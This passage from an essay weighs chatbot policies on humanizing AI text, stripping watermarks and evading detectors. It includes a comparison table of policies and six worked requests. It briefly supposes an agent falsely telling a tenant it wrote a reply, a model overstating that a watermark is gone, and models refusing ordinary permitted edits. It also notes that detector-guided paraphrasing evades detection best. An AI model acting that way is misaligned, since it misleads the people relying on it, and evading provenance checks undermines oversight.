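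The OpenAI and Google rules mainly target people who mislead others about authorship. They don't require a blogger to mention that a chatbot helped with an ordinary post. Anthropic does require disclosure when someone receives advice or a decision based on Claude's recommendation in fields such as medicine, law and employment. Its rules for these fields also cover findings of academic misconduct, so a university that asks Claude whether a student cheated must have a qualified person review the answer, and must tell the student that it used AI.

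Besides usage policies, which bind customers, OpenAI publishes instructions for the models themselves. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells a model to obey users unless a higher-ranking instruction conflicts with the request or the request falls into a category that calls for refusal or a safer kind of answer. Under that principle, a model should help restyle a text unless a more specific rule forbids it. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* doesn't mention disguising AI text.

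### How models respond in practice

AI models don't always follow their written instructions. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o followed the Model Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These averages cover many kinds of behaviour, so they don't show how the models handle a request to disguise AI text. If 10 of 1,000 test cases were such requests, a model could get all of them wrong and still score 89%.

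Judging by some experiments described earlier, commercial models have helped disguise AI text, at least when nobody mentioned an exam or a victim. OpenAI's o1-pro wrote 30 articles for Russell and colleagues under instructions to get past expert readers, and GPT-5.6 Luna paraphrased watermarked answers for Luan and colleagues. Masrour and colleagues found that some commercial humanizers are ordinary chat models with special instructions. But these experiments measured what rewriting does to a text, not how often models refuse to do it.

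A proper test would give a model the same essay many times and change only the stated purpose: a personal blog, a course that bans AI, a response to a false accusation, or no purpose at all. Researchers would have to count both refusals of honest writers and help for users who say they are cheating, because otherwise a model that refused everyone would get a perfect score. They would also need to check the rewritten text, since a model may agree to a task and then do it badly.

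### What the EU Code's promise implies

The Code's signatories have also promised not to offer or promote tools whose purpose is to circumvent machine-readable marks. That promise doesn't rule out ordinary paraphrasing, which has many other purposes. Edwards makes a similar point about hacking laws. She writes that every text editor strips out metadata, and that she uses one to do this whenever she prepares a Word document for posting online.

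Removing tells doesn't conflict with the promise either, because tells aren't marks. Nor does getting past a detector such as Pangram, which doesn't look for marks. A model that helps a student evade Pangram may be helping him cheat, but its provider hasn't broken this part of the Code.

The request "Remove Claude's watermark from this article" is harder to judge. On a narrow reading, the promise is about products, and a general chatbot doesn't become a removal tool because one user asks it to remove a mark. On a broad reading, a chatbot that reliably removes marks on request does the same job as a removal tool. The wording favours the narrow reading because it refers to the purpose of the tool, not of each request. The broad reading better explains why anyone would want the promise, since marks are of little use if the companies that add them also help people remove them. The Code therefore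 probably doesn't oblige a model to refuse, but refusing is the more natural way to keep the promise.

A signatory would clearly break the commitment by advertising watermark removal as a feature, and probably also by listing another developer's "watermark remover" in its own catalogue of assistants. Recommending such a tool in a chat comes closer to a breach than paraphrasing does, because promotion is one of the things signatories have agreed to avoid. The wording of Bontcheva and colleagues also covers other companies' marks, so Google couldn't offer a tool for removing Claude's.

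The answer is less clear when a separate company builds a humanizer on a signatory's model, because that company offers the tool and the signatory only supplies the model. Still, it would be awkward for the signatory to keep supplying the model if it knew its customer was advertising watermark removal.

The Code's separate promise to preserve metadata marks on users' files is more definite. A chatbot that removed the Content Credential from a user's PDF simply because the user asked would conflict with that promise.

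### The model's honesty and the user's

If someone sincerely asks a chatbot whether it is a person, it should never answer yes, because that would be its own false statement to someone relying on the answer. Anthropic requires businesses that build consumer chatbots on Claude to tell people they are dealing with AI, either at the start of each chat or in the product's interface. Role-play the user has set up is different, because the user already knows they are talking to an AI.

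When a model drafts text for a user to send, the statement is the user's. If a chatbot drafts a man's apology to his sister and includes the line "I have thought about this all week", he makes that claim when he sends the letter, and he is the one who knows whether it is true. Similarly, a speechwriter who gives a senator the line "I grew up on a farm" isn't claiming to have grown up on one. Writing a draft can still be wrong, because people can do wrong by helping with a deception even if they say nothing false.

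A chatbot can sometimes tell from the conversation that a requested statement would be false, for example when a user asks it to add "I wrote this without AI" to an essay it has just written. Outside fiction, the chatbot should decline and offer an accurate sentence, such as "I used AI to draft this essay". Bontcheva and colleagues encourage providers to build in an optional visible label for AI content, which would make honest disclosure easier.

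The distinction is less clear when an AI agent sends messages itself. Suppose an agent answers email for a landlord, and a tenant asks, "Did you write this yourself?" If the agent replies "Yes" in the landlord's name without consulting him, it has misled the tenant directly. It should say that an AI assistant wrote the message or pass the question to the landlord. A model can't always tell which situation it is in, because, as OpenAI notes, a model running inside a developer's software can't know whether there is a separate user or what that person sees.

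A model should also be honest about its own work. It can't know whether a watermark is gone without access to the provider's private detector, so "I have removed the watermark" would be a guess. If it won't do part of a task, it should say so, because the user may otherwise rely on work that wasn't done.

### Four possible policies

One policy is to **help with every request**, treating a chatbot like a word processor, which works the same whatever the user is writing. This policy never turns away an honest writer, gives nobody a reason to lie, and doesn't require the model to guess at motives. Its defenders can also point out that anyone a chatbot refuses can easily use a humanizer or run an open-weight model at home.

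The fact that users could get the same help elsewhere is a weaker reason to give it than it seems. A locksmith shouldn't open a door for a man who says he plans to rob the house, even if another locksmith would. The large chatbots are also the easiest substitutes for one another. If all of them declined openly dishonest requests, a student would have to find another tool and perhaps pay for it, which might be enough to stop someone acting on impulse. Helping with everything would also mean treating a request for 200 fake reviews the same as a request for one cover letter.

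A model that refused every request to make text sound less like AI wouldn't need to judge anyone's purpose, but it couldn't apply the rule consistently, because the same edit can remove a sign of AI writing and improve a sentence. Users would soon learn to ask for "clearer" prose instead. Providers also remove these signs from their own products. OpenAI reports that one update in 2026 reduced teaser-like phrases such as "You'll never believe…" and that another produced fewer answers overloaded with bullet points. It would be strange for a company to make these changes for everyone and then have its model refuse a user who asks for them.

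Under one policy, the model helps with style but not with defeating watermarks or detectors. It judges the request by what it targets, so it doesn't have to guess the user's motive. This distinction matters for detectors because paraphrasing guided by a detector's scores evades detection far better than plain paraphrasing. An AI agent that restyles an essay but won't keep checking drafts against a detector withholds the more effective method. The distinction matters much less for watermarks, because a thorough paraphrase usually hides a watermark whether or not anyone intended it.

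This policy also leads the model to misjudge some requests. The model would refuse to help a student who wrote her own essay and wants to avoid a false accusation, because she mentions a detector, but it would help a seller who wants fake reviews as long as he doesn't mention one.

A model could **decide by stated purpose and context**. This policy comes closest to addressing the moral question, which depends on what readers will believe and whether they are entitled to the truth. Its weakness is that users can lie. A student who gets a refusal can open a new chat and call his coursework a blog post. But context is harder to disguise than a stated purpose. An uploaded assignment sheet may prohibit AI, and a request for 200 customers' opinions of one blender is clearly a request for fake reviews.

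Honest users may resent being asked about their purpose, and some have good reasons not to answer. Requiring every writer to justify wanting livelier prose would be nearly as irritating as refusing every request.

In an invented example, 1,000 people ask a chatbot to make a text sound more human, and 100 of them intend to deceive someone. One in five of the deceivers it refuses gives up, and the rest use another tool. Fifty honest users and 40 deceivers mention a detector or watermark, and 30 deceivers reveal their purpose. A chatbot that judges requests by their purpose mistakenly refuses nine honest users.

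| Policy | Honest users refused | Deceptions prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Help with everything | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse everything | 900 | 20 |
| Help with style only | 50 | 8 |
| Decide by purpose and context | 9 | 6 |
| The same, once only ten deceivers reveal their purpose | 9 | 2 |

Refusing every request prevents the most deception, but it turns away 45 honest users for each deception it prevents. If half of the 1,000 users were deceivers, it would turn away five. A provider that knows what its customers mostly want could therefore choose a different policy for a general chatbot than for a service sold mainly to students. Deciding by the user's stated purpose prevents little deception, and even less once people learn to lie, but it places little burden on honest users.

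The table gives all deceptions equal weight, whatever their scale. One humanizer company might send a model more texts in a day than a university's students submit in a year, and each request could look harmless. A model that processes one conversation at a time can't detect this pattern, but the provider can, because it sees the whole account. Anthropic's policy already bans building or selling tools for deceptive campaigns, as well as using several accounts to avoid detection. Much of the useful enforcement probably belongs at the account level, not in the model's response to a single user.

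Providers have commercial reasons for whichever policy they choose. A provider whose chatbot refuses harmless edits loses customers, and some of Anthropic's subscribers cancelled over the watermark alone. OpenAI trusts that developers who impose "overly restrictive rules on end users will be less competitive". Providers may also want watermarks to last. Both Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their output to train other models, and a durable watermark might help them show that a rival had broken this rule. A company that allows restyling but refuses to strip watermarks may be right to do both, but the policy also serves its own interests.

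The best policy is for a model to help with style freely, without asking for reasons, but to refuse when the request or its context shows that the user means to deceive someone who relies on knowing who wrote the text. The model should also normally decline to defeat a provenance mark, because honest users rarely need that and the provider has promised not to offer tools for it.

### Six requests

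The table shows what each policy would have the model do with six requests.

| Request | Help with everything | Refuse everything | Style only | Purpose and context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blog post with fewer clichés | Help | Refuse | Help | Help |
| A non-native speaker's own essay | Help | Refuse | Help, but not to beat a detector | Help, if the course allows it |
| Coursework under an AI ban | Help | Refuse | Help | Refuse, but teach the subject |
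| 200 reviews by invented customers | Help | Refuse | Help | Refuse |
| A whistleblower's letter | Help | Refuse | Help | Help |
| "Strip the watermark from this text" | Help | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse, except for research or security work |

Helping with the blog post is easy to justify, because its readers want something worth reading and the writer has usually promised them nothing about how she produced it. The model can do more than swap words. If the draft calls a bakery "a testament to community spirit", the model can ask what the bakery does. The writer may then replace the cliché with a fact that only she could supply, such as that the bakery gives away unsold bread on Fridays.

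The non-native speaker wrote her essay herself but worries that a detector will flag her plain English. A complete rewrite could easily make her position worse, since Saha and colleagues found that humanized text can be more likely to trigger GPTZero. A full rewrite by Claude would also add a detectable watermark, while Anthropic says a few grammar corrections might not. The model should therefore correct her mistakes without otherwise changing her sentences, and suggest that she keep her drafts.

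If the student asks for a version that will pass a particular detector, the combined policy offers no fully satisfactory answer. Her aim is honest, but the model can't verify that she wrote the essay, and a student who didn't write his could make the same claim. The model can explain why detectors misjudge some writers and help her prepare a reply to an accusation, without repeatedly rewriting her essay to lower its detector score.

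A student who asks a model to restyle a chatbot's essay for a course that bans all AI use is trying to mislead his teacher about what he can do. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies both prohibit this. The model should decline the rewrite and offer to explain the subject or write practice questions, if the course permits that. If he never mentions the course, the model will probably help him. It could prevent this only by refusing all such rewrites, which would also deny help to every honest writer who asks.

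The request for product reviews can be judged without such guesswork. The 200 customers don't exist, so they have no experiences to report, and the varied styles serve only to make shoppers think the customers are real. A policy of helping only with style would permit this request, because it involves neither a mark nor a detector, yet it is probably the most harmful of the six. The answer could be different for a shop that wants 200 real reviews translated, or for a researcher who needs invented reviews to test a filter for fakes.

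The whistleblower is a nurse who wants to report falsified safety records without her manager recognising her writing style. The model should help her without demanding a justification that would make her reveal more. It should also warn her that the details in her letter and her conversation with the chatbot might identify her, and that these are larger risks than Claude's watermark, which carries nothing that identifies her. OpenAI's terms, for example, let the company use people's prompts to comply with the law. She should also check every date and figure against her original, because rewriting often alters them and one error could discredit her.

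A user who asks a model to strip a watermark may have an innocent reason, such as a fear that readers will mistake AI editing for AI authorship. The model can suggest adding a note that says what the AI did, or rewriting the text in the user's own words. It should also warn the user that its own rewrite might add another watermark. If the model refuses, the user can open a new chat and ask for a paraphrase, and will probably get one, so refusing changes very little for a single article. Refusing matters more when a business wants 10,000 articles stripped, because the provider can see the volume and close the account.
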